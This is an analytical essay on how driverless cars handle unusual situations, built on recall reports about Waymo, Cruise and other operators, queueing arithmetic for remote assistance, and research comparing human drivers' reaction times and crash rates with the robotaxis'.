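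Causal reasoning matters more when a scene has no close precedent. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes such a scene outside his house on a steep street in San Francisco. In November 2025, a large delivery truck had stopped there facing uphill, and its driver was moving a nine-foot load that stuck out beyond the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and started to squeeze past. Brooks walked straight at it until it backed away, but it tried to pass twice more. Eventually it paused, which Brooks took as a sign of remote assistance, then turned round and drove back up the hill.

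Brooks says that any human driver would have worked out that the truck was there to make a delivery and would leave by driving up the hill, so a car waiting above it was in the way and ought to turn round. A person can reach this conclusion without having seen anything similar. This is a single anecdote, though, and Brooks didn't have the car's logs, which might have shown that the software failed to detect the load. That would be a failure of perception rather than of reasoning. Some human drivers would probably have tried to squeeze past too.

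The claim that learned systems lack reasoning has become outdated faster than the argument's other premises. In June 2025 Marcus supported it with an Apple study that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Anthropic's model Claude solved the puzzle with seven discs less than 80 per cent of the time and hardly ever solved it with eight, which takes at least 255 moves. Marcus acknowledged that many people also fail with eight discs. Readers commenting on his article soon reported that chatbots had solved the puzzle for them with eight and nine discs.

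That evidence is now out of date. As of late 2026, the leading AI models can work through long and unfamiliar problems, including mathematics that experts had been unable to solve. It is no longer plausible that a system trained on data cannot reason its way to something new. But success in mathematics does not show that such a system can reason well about a street, because situations on a street are not precisely stated the way mathematical problems are.

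Mitchell's more recent work supports a narrower doubt. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave models puzzles made of coloured grids and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the grids came as text, some models were as accurate as people but relied more often on superficial shortcuts that happened to work. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, although the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Mitchell has moved from asking whether machines have common sense to asking whether they reach right answers for reasons that will hold in other situations. The models tested are older than today's, but how a system reaches its answers matters for cars, which start from images and can't count on a shortcut working in the next city.

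The other difficulty is time, because a large model may need several seconds to reason through a scene. In three seconds, a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 40 metres, and on a dry road it could have braked to a standstill in less than two. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore no use when a child runs out from between parked cars. The car needs to detect the child quickly and brake hard, and a human driver would have no time to reflect either. Reasoning is more useful in a scene like the one outside Brooks's house, where the car could have waited for half a minute without harming anyone.

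Many situations fall between these extremes. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowed down because something seemed odd. He then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash that he could not see and would have caught with his car. His first, fast reaction was only to be careful, which gave him time to work out the cause. A car could do something similar if a fast system slowed it down while a slower one examined the scene, but the fast system would still have to react to the oddness.

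Another way to save time is to do the reasoning beforehand. In an August blog post, Waymo (2026) describes training small, efficient "student" models from larger "teacher" models, which reduces the computing needed on board. A student might learn the results of reasoning that would take too long on the road. But it learns from scenes the teacher has dealt with, so in a scene unlike any of those, it again depends on how well its learning carries over.

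Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say they are developing end-to-end systems capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Olson agrees with the sceptics that memorising cases is hopeless, and compares it to trying to collect every Pokémon. He says a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has a "superpower" because the teenager can reason through completely new situations. But he concludes that companies should build systems that model how people and the world behave, which would also need much less data. The sceptics' observation about people therefore gives his industry a research goal, and the argument against learned systems works only if that research fails.

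### Stopping without understanding

A car that cannot interpret a scene may still be able to stop. This matters for the claim that failures are frequent or grave, because the software could often fail to interpret a scene without anyone getting hurt. If every such car stopped harmlessly, the software's lack of common sense would only delay passengers and cost the operator some money.

Low speed makes unfamiliar situations easier to handle. At 5 miles per hour a vehicle has one thirty-sixth of the kinetic energy it has at 30, and it can stop almost at once. Shwartz accepted in 2021 that a shuttle running back and forth along one road at that speed would probably be safe, but he was less sure about a taxi covering a large area in all weather.

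Stopping can also be dangerous. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across traffic, then braked to a stop in the middle of the junction. Cummings reports that it had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car drove straight on and hit it, injuring people in both vehicles. She also describes "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and may be hit from behind. In 2023 she put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at about twice that for cars driven by people, but most driverless miles have been recorded since then.

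Whether a car should stop depends on the place as well as the obstacle. Suppose that driving on has a probability *p* of causing a crash, that a crash has a penalty of 100, and that stopping has a penalty of *s*. Stopping is better whenever 100*p* is greater than *s*. On a quiet street, *s* might be 0.1, so the car should stop if the chance of a crash is above 0.1 per cent. In a live freeway lane, *s* might be 5, so the car should keep going, perhaps slowly, unless the chance is above 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but with real values the threshold would still depend on where the car is. The car therefore needs to know something about its location, even though it doesn't need to identify the strange object ahead.

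A map can supply some of the knowledge a car needs to stop safely, but it cannot show that a fire crew is about to unroll a hose across the street or that an ambulance is coming up behind. In those cases, the car stops because it does not understand the situation, yet it needs some of that same understanding to stop safely.

Stopping also does more harm when many cars do it together. Cummings mentions a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their remote operations centre and caused a large traffic jam. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars could already treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but some of them asked a person to confirm first. In the company's account, which Brooks quotes, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the spike in requests created a backlog. It doesn't take many cars to create one. If 1,000 cars each send one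 request in the same ten minutes, and each request takes half a minute to answer, the company needs 50 assistants to keep up. Each stop was cautious on its own, but together they blocked junctions that emergency vehicles might have needed.

We need data, rather than reasoning about what software understands, to judge how often self-driving cars get confused and how serious the results are. The data must cover how often confusion occurs, how many episodes end in a harmless stop and how many injuries result, for both self-driving cars and human drivers.

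### Cannot yet, cannot by this method, cannot ever

When sceptics say that learned systems cannot cope with novelty, they could mean that today's systems are not good enough, that the current way of building them will never be good enough, or that no learned system ever could be.

There is good evidence that learned systems cannot yet cope with novelty, most of it from the industry's own use of remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, after writing to seven companies in 2026, reported that they still rely on remote workers to help their cars through difficult situations. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* observes that the companies do not even claim to handle unusual situations better than human drivers. Cummings now makes this central to her case. In Fortune's *Why the robotaxis of the future must be more than robots* (2021), she said that nobody had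 worked out how to make cars see the world well enough to make the right decisions. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says that "there is no such thing as truly self-driving cars", because they all have remote operators "babysitting them".

That overstates what remote assistance shows, since a car that gets remote advice still steers and brakes itself. How much the help matters depends on how often the cars need it. Brooks writes that they are believed to need it every few miles, but the companies don't advertise the figure.

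Cummings also says in the 2026 interview that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", giving different answers to the same question. This is usually true of chatbots, because the software picks each word partly at random. A driving network need not choose its output at random, and with fixed settings it will normally give the same output for exactly the same input. Her earlier observation is more relevant to cars, which may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the sun's angle changes. A test passed in the morning may therefore not predict what happens in the evening.

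Driverless cars may improve sooner than the sceptics expect. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early by his own count, though he objected that it had humans in the loop and was less flexible about where it stopped. A year later he gave Waymo a good chance of reaching 10 US cities by the end of 2026, and it had reached 15 by the end of October. He still predicts that driverless taxis will not serve every street in Cambridgeport before 2035. Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI work at Tesla, explains why progress can be slow. In *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos quotes him describing a perfect demonstration ride in a Waymo around 2014. Karpathy thought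 then that the technology was very close, but it still took a long time because a product, unlike a demonstration, has to work when failure has serious consequences.

Marcus's view is closest to "cannot by this method." Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that large language models will probably never deliver what their developers promised, but that artificial general intelligence could. In June 2025 he allowed that other forms of deep learning might eventually thrive, especially those that combine well with symbols (explicit rules and programs).

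This version of the conclusion holds only if the limits on generalising persist however much data and computing a company adds, and the results of the past two years make that harder to believe. The method also keeps changing. Most driverless cars already combine networks with maps, written rules and human help, so a conclusion about networks alone would not show what the combination can do. It would apply best to a single network trained only to imitate recordings of human drivers. Waymo also doubts pure end-to-end designs. It says that large models can develop complex reasoning, but that a system going straight from pixels to steering commands risks failures that nobody can explain. According to Axios, Waymo tried the same tools as its rivals and judged their safety protections insufficient. Waymo is defending its own approach against competitors, but it agrees with Marcus that a bigger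 network is not enough.

None of the premises supports the claim that learned systems can never cope with novelty. People face endless novelty too, and the proof about detecting unfamiliar inputs limits any learner that makes no assumptions. The five sceptics do not make that claim either. Brooks wrote in 2017 that "it will all get solved", Shwartz expected some vehicles to be safe within narrow limits, and Cummings said in 2023 that she was not calling for a ban. Koopman comes closer when he writes that catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", adding, "If it can be done at all." But he is discussing whether companies can collect and fix enough rare cases at a reasonable cost. To rule out learned drivers permanently, someone would have to identify something the human brain does on the road that no trainable machine could do.

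## What driverless cars have done in unusual situations

The most detailed public evidence on how driverless cars fail comes from recalls. A company that recalls its driving software in the United States must send NHTSA a report describing the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. Companies write these reports themselves, often in a few guarded sentences, but a reader can usually work out whether the car detected what mattered, interpreted it correctly and acted safely. The reader can usually also tell whether the fix enabled the software to handle the situation or only kept cars away from it. If the sceptics are right about common sense, most of the failures should be errors of interpretation.

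Most of the cases involve Waymo cars. Waymo has by far the largest driverless fleet in the United States, so it would probably have the most incidents even if its cars were better than everyone else's.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides on them in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix in 2026, one on April 11 and five on April 19, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software had not recognised the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognise closures.

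On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated their lane from a closed one. This time Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the work zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software didn't recognise the work zone, it needs more examples of work zones. If it did, the planner's penalty for crossing a line of cones was too small relative to the penalty for staying near some other hazard. Engineers can raise the penalty for crossing cones, but it has to stay below the penalty for a collision, because a car should knock over a cone rather than hit a person.

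The Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* quotes a post on X from that month by a passenger who thought they "were about to die" when their car swerved around large trucks, entered a closed road and sped away from police. A remote operator reportedly intervened.

Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software between June 16 and June 29 to improve how they handled work zones. The update improved recognition of the zones and gave them priority over other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down whenever it detected that it might be in a work zone, rather than only when it was certain. Waymo added more remote assistance for cars that still got into one. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25, although *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) dates the return to California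 and Arizona freeways to late July and early August.

The improvement did not last. Waymo's next recall report lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that a crew had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents.

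California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three Waymos that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, but press accounts disagree about when this happened. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the date as November 5, while KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places it in the following week, which would fit the three cars of November 9. Either way, it happened after the update that was meant to keep the cars out of closed lanes.

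The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on November 11. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the driverless freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said the latest incidents came after Waymo had made corrections in response to what happened on May 18. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

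Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", but paused driverless freeway service in its other markets too. On November 19, it filed a recall related to closed lanes. When Rivers wrote about the recall on November 30, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim one.

Of the 24 entries into closed lanes in the spring and autumn reports, 15 happened on just three days, so "isolated" describes them poorly. Cars with identical software are more likely than human drivers to repeat each other's mistakes, such as misreading a line of cones, until the company steps in. The 24 entries could therefore represent a much smaller number of separate faults. That is less reassuring for road workers, because one confusing closure can let in several cars on the same night.

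### Police officers in the road

On November 6, a Waymo met a police traffic break on Interstate 280. It certainly detected the patrol cars, because it manoeuvred around them, but accounts of its behaviour differ. Potter, using a passenger's video and the highway patrol's confirmation, reports that it edged towards a gap and hesitated. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Barmann reports that it tried to pass two patrol cars at speed and then to get around an officer who swerved to block it.

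All three describe cars failing to interpret what the police were doing. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. When he first encountered one, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. A driverless car could do the same without recognizing a traffic break if it had a general rule against overtaking a police car that is weaving across the road with its lights on. Hogan doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, but he worries that workers or police may step into a road they believe is closed while a car is still driving along it.

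One of the two recalls filed on November 19 covers closed freeway lanes, and the other covers junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Neither is specifically about traffic breaks, but the freeway pause keeps Waymo's cars away from most of them for now.

The recall for hand-directed junctions followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers's article describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. So the car detected the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but it apparently stopped obeying once it could no longer see the officer.

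A human driver would assume that the officer was still behind the passing lorry. Software needs a rule for how long an instruction remains valid after the last image that showed it. The car may move off while the officer is still holding traffic if the period is too short, or wait for an officer who has left if it is too long. A better solution is to keep the officer on the list of objects, with an estimated position behind the obstruction, until the car gets a clear view of the empty spot. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall, but it has not published enough detail to show which solution it chose.

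Regulators were already concerned about how driverless cars behave around emergency crews, and NHTSA issued a demand about first responders in July 2026. California now has a rule that reduces how much the cars have to interpret emergency scenes on their own. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains that emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to clear its fleet from an area, or keep it out, within two minutes. This should help at a large fire, but it is less useful in the first moments of an emergency, because somebody at the scene has to find time to send the request and a car at 30 miles per hour covers a mile in two minutes.

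### School buses and schoolchildren

The United States has nearly half a million school buses, and drivers generally have to stop when one flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. This situation is fairly common. In December 2025 NHTSA told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it had opened an investigation, prompted by a media report of a car that failed to stop and remain stopped for such a bus.

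Waymo explained the cause a week later, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove past the flashing lights to get out of the way.

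The car had detected the bus and was stopping as it should when a second rule, sensible in itself, overrode the rule to stop. Both rules existed before August, but they had not conflicted in this way until the predictions changed.

In Waymo's first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company decided on a fix on October 30, 38 days after the first case, and finished installing it on November 17. By then, the cars had received 12 citations but had no collisions.

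The fix addressed the conflict between the two rules, but the violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The violations may well have more than one cause. In the Austin incident of January 12, 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board preliminarily found that the car had asked a remote assistant whether the school bus had active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered no.

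Eleven days later, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, it happened during morning drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6 before hitting the child.

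Detection and braking seem to have worked well here, but it is less clear whether the car had been driving slowly enough for the scene. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. By Waymo's figures, that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253, which is the square of 15.9. If those figures are accurate and the child had followed the same path, a car that began braking at the same spot from 15 miles per hour, two less than the actual speed, would have stopped before reaching the child. A driver who took the crossing guard and the double-parked cars as a warning might have been going that slowly, though many parents driving their children to school would not have been.

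### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a creek, according to Korea Daily's *Waymo Suspends Freeway Service After New Software Glitch*. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross. The defect was that on faster roads, the software might slow the car for such water without stopping it.

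Cameras and lidar show the surface of muddy water but usually not its depth. People have trouble judging the depth too, so American safety campaigns tell drivers to turn around rather than guess. A foot of fast-moving water can carry away most cars. Slowing down usually gives a car time to collect more data, but a car approaching a flood may get no more data about the depth until it is in the water. Waymo didn't explain why the problem was confined to faster roads. The planner may have given stopping there a high penalty because of the traffic behind.

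Waymo's immediate weather restrictions and map changes kept its cars away from floods but did not make them better at handling one. NHTSA replied that the company had not supplied a remedy and told it to file an amended report.

The restrictions soon proved inadequate. After another Waymo stopped in flood water in Atlanta, the company paused its service in the city, according to the Miami Herald. SFist (2026) reported in late May that Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather. Waymo can keep its cars away from flood water only if it knows where the water will be, and when it doesn't know, it has to suspend service across a whole city to be safe.

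### The San Francisco power cut

When the power failed across a large part of San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars detected that the traffic lights were out, but many stood still while they waited for a remote assistant to confirm this.

A remote assistant doesn't normally watch a car continuously, so the car has to decide when to ask for help. Asking about a dark traffic light makes sense on an ordinary day. If one signal out of hundreds looks dead, the car may have failed to see a working light, and driving through could be fatal.

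In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban environments. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If all 3,000 were on the road, 70 people working without pause could give each car an average of 84 seconds of attention an hour, or 2.3 per cent of the time. The real figure for a fully active fleet must be lower, or cars would constantly be queuing for help.

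That staffing level works as long as cars need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, 20 assistants who each spend half a minute on a request can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose the power fails. After every five minutes of driving, each car reaches a dark junction and asks for confirmation. The assistants still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer once every 25 minutes on average. It drives for five of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other 20, so about 800 of the cars are standing still at any moment.

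Doubling the number of assistants to 40 reduces the average wait to seven and a half minutes but still leaves 600 cars stationary. If the cars instead ask for help at only one dark junction in ten, 20 requests arrive per minute, and the original 20 assistants can answer them with almost no queue.

Waymo chose a similar remedy after the power cut, saying it would give its cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. This saves labour, and the reasoning is sound. When every signal in a district looks dead, a car is much less likely to have simply missed a working light, so confirmation adds little.

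The same kind of queue could form after an earthquake or during a mobile network failure, and the network failure would also cut the cars off from their assistants.

### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise's worst crash ended its driverless service and eventually the company. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

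Few drivers would have avoided the initial impact, but the dragging was a software failure. The software lost track of the woman once she was under the car and misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but a person who had just run someone over would know not to move the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after this kind of collision.

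Cruise's dealings with regulators harmed the company as much as the crash did. Staff met officials the next day and played a video of the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that internet trouble had interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. They had relied on the video to show it. The DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed the DMV's account.

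On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written crash report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Regulators would have had difficulty reconstructing the full sequence without Cruise's recordings, because the other driver had fled and the woman was in no condition to explain what the car had done. Investigators depend more on the company when a car is driverless, since they have no driver to question.

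### Other operators

Amazon's Zoox has a much smaller fleet and a shorter record. In May 2025 it recalled 270 vehicles after one of its robotaxis wrongly predicted the movement of a car approaching from the side on an ordinary street in Las Vegas, and the two collided. In December 2025 it recalled 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed the centre line near junctions or stopped in front of oncoming traffic, also on ordinary streets.

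Tesla's record is hard to judge. When it started its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, each car carried an employee who could prevent a mistake from becoming an incident. The company also asked NHTSA to withhold the written descriptions of its crashes as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders could count the crashes but not work out what the cars had detected or how they had interpreted it.

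The clearest public account of a Chinese operator's failure comes from California, where Pony.ai used to test. A California State Assembly paper describes how errors switched off the driving system of one of its vehicles, which soon hit barriers in the road. The cause was a fault in the code, not an unusual situation. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles, and NHTSA accepted its correction.

In China, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025. The passenger was unhurt. In Wuhan in March 2026, many cars stopped abnormally and became obstacles at the same time, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. Chinese authorities generally publish less about individual failures than NHTSA does, so a shorter list of incidents there is not evidence of better driving.

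### Detection, interpretation and repair

| Case | Detected what mattered? | Interpreted it correctly? | What the car did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway work zones, April and May 2026 | Missed ramp signs; unclear for cones | No | Drove in at speed | Software taught it; incidents recurred |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Unclear | No | Drove in; no collisions | Keeps it away |
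| Police traffic break | Yes | No | Tried to pass | Keeps it away |
| Hand-directed junction | Yes, until something blocked the view | At first | Failed to stay stopped; collision | Software |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | At first | Drove past | Software; violations continued |
| Flooded road | Yes | Only in part | Slowed but drove in | Keeps it away |
| Power cut | Yes | Yes, but sought confirmation | Blocked junctions | Software |
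| Cruise dragging | Lost track of the woman | No | Dragged her | Software |

The cars detected what mattered in five of the eight cases, so better sensors alone would not have prevented most of these failures. The sceptics are right that the cars have trouble understanding what situations mean. Someone who knows why a school bus puts out its stop arm would be unlikely to think that driving past it was helpful.

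Cones, school buses and police officers are everyday sights, so the failures don't fit the idea of an endless supply of strange events. In several cases, two reasonable rules conflicted and the software followed the wrong one. Cars got out of the way of a bus they should have waited for, or cleared the lane when they should have stayed where they were. The Cruise car and many of the cars at school buses and hand-directed junctions had already stopped, and their mistake was moving again. That mistake is easier to test for than novelty in general, because a company can simulate every situation in which its car should stay stopped and check whether any other rule can make it move.

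Repairs have been less encouraging. Keeping cars away from difficult situations takes effect within hours but reduces the service. Updating the software takes weeks or months and may fix only one of several causes. In June, Waymo tried to improve how its cars handled freeway work zones, but in November it had to take them off the freeways.

None of these cases gives a failure rate, because nobody reports the closed lanes that a car passed without trouble. The 11 mistakes Waymo's cars made in autumn 2026 would mean they failed at about one closure in 90 if they encountered 1,000, or about one in 9,000 if they encountered 100,000. Waymo did count the dark signals its cars crossed during the power cut, but that number is of limited use without a count of the junctions where they got stuck. The count of failures is also incomplete, since some become public only because a passenger or another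 driver was filming. Calculating a rate would require a log of every closure, school bus and officer directing traffic that the cars met, including those they failed to notice. To find the ones the cars missed, someone would have to check the recordings against another source, such as road crews' schedules or the cameras on the buses.

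## How people cope with surprise, and how crash rates compare

The sceptics judge self-driving cars against a person who meets something strange, works out what it means and responds sensibly. People often manage this when they have time to think. In an emergency they have a few seconds at most, and researchers who stage emergencies find that the result depends heavily on whether there is an obvious way to avoid the hazard.

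### Reacting to the unexpected

Drivers react more slowly to events they don't expect. In an influential 2000 review, Marc Green put reaction time at about 0.7 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 9 metres in 0.7 seconds and 20 metres in 1.5 seconds.

A fixed reaction time did not fit later experiments well. Across studies in which the car ahead braked, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the initial gap between the cars explained 88 per cent of the variation. Drivers react faster when the danger is more urgent. As Waymo (2022) points out, traditional methods therefore overestimate reaction times in emergencies that develop quickly and underestimate them in those that develop slowly.

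Johan Engström and colleagues at Waymo proposed a model in which surprise sets the timing. A driver following another car expects it to keep going. Brake lights on an empty freeway contradict that expectation and start the clock, while brake lights in front of a red signal do not, because the driver was expecting them. As the car ahead looms larger, the evidence mounts until the driver abandons the original expectation and brakes. Engström's team calls the time from the first contradictory sign to clear evidence of danger the ramp-up time. Using 36 real rear-end crashes and near-crashes, filmed in volunteers' cars, they arrived at this formula:

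reaction time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The predicted reaction time is 0.63 seconds if the danger is unmistakable at once and 1.57 seconds if it takes two seconds to become clear. Individual drivers vary a great deal, and ramp-up time accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the 36 events. The formula also covers only emergencies that call for one sudden manoeuvre, so it doesn't predict how long people need to work out what a police officer wants.

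Waymo uses the model to create an imaginary driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), who is sober, alert and already looking at the hazard. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company simulates conflicts started by another road user, then compares its software with NIEON on both total collisions and collisions that cause injury. Engineers can make the test stricter by lowering the 0.63, which is like choosing a quicker group of people. NIEON can both brake and steer around a hazard, a combination that *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes as pioneering. Real drivers are not always as attentive as NIEON. Engström's team set aside 14 of the 60 events it examined because the driver had looked away, and another five because the driver never responded.

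Attentive drivers can fail too when a hazard is ambiguous. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) had 64 British drivers travel at 40 miles per hour in a simulator. After about 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car began to move into the driver's lane, on a course that would have hit them head-on in five seconds. For some drivers, it kept going across the lane, which left room to pass on the side nearer the centre of the road. For others, it stayed close to the centre line, which left room on the kerb side. Of the 42 drivers in these two groups, 39 avoided a crash. For the other 22, the car headed for the middle of the lane and might have gone either way, and 19 of them crashed.

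The three who escaped steered towards the centre without braking, and only one of them stayed on the road afterwards. Everyone in that group could have avoided the crash the same way, but nobody could have known it at the time. If the oncoming car had swung back into its own lane, steering towards the centre could have caused the collision. Johnson and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for using hindsight to call such choices irrational.

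They also review a 1991 experiment in which a car pulled out from the side and stopped in the driver's path, leaving 2 to 2.8 seconds to avoid it. Drivers typically reacted within a second, but 80 per cent hit the car. In another study, drivers crashed much more often in their first simulated emergency than in the next seven. People evidently benefit from practice they rarely get on real roads. A self-driving fleet has an advantage because engineers can update every car after one has an emergency, provided they find a fix that works.

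In one critical scenario described in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), about a tenth of participants crashed without any noticeable response, possibly because they were distracted.

Johnson and Engström work for Waymo, which benefits from evidence that human drivers are fallible, and people may drive differently in a simulator. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that people handle sudden surprises reliably. They are less relevant to a case like the delivery truck outside Brooks's house, where any driver would have had time to think.

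### People at school buses, roadworks and floods

People also fail in the everyday situations that trouble driverless cars, but most public statistics are counts of violations or deaths rather than failure rates.

In a 2019 survey by the association of state school transport directors, about 131,000 American bus drivers counted about 95,000 vehicles illegally passing their buses on a single day, or nearly three for every four buses. To get a failure rate, we would also need to know how many vehicles should have stopped. If each bus put out its stop arm 20 times that day and two vehicles faced it each time, about one driver in 55 broke the law. If five vehicles faced it each time, about one in 140 did.

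About 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, and most of them are drivers or passengers rather than workers. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that more than half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. These figures count deaths, whereas most of the incidents in Waymo's recall reports hurt nobody. When a person drives through a coned-off lane unharmed, the incident is seldom recorded.

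The causes probably differ as well. Most drivers know what the stop arm means, but someone who passes a stopped school bus may be in a hurry or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars passed buses in autumn 2025 because one rule in their software overrode another. So the sceptics may be right that people understand the situation better, even if they don't stop more reliably.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The figures published in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles through June. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file. The human crash rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties.

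Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
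| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Any injury: vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Any injury: front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 |
| Any injury: single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Any injury: pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 |
| Any injury: cyclist involved | 65 | 9 |

The totals work out to 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 82 per cent fewer with any injury, and 82 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment. The 95 per cent figure is based on only three crashes. A fleet whose true average was anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes could plausibly have had three, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

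*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Compared with human benchmarks, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The newer figures use the same methods, and Waymo publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculations.

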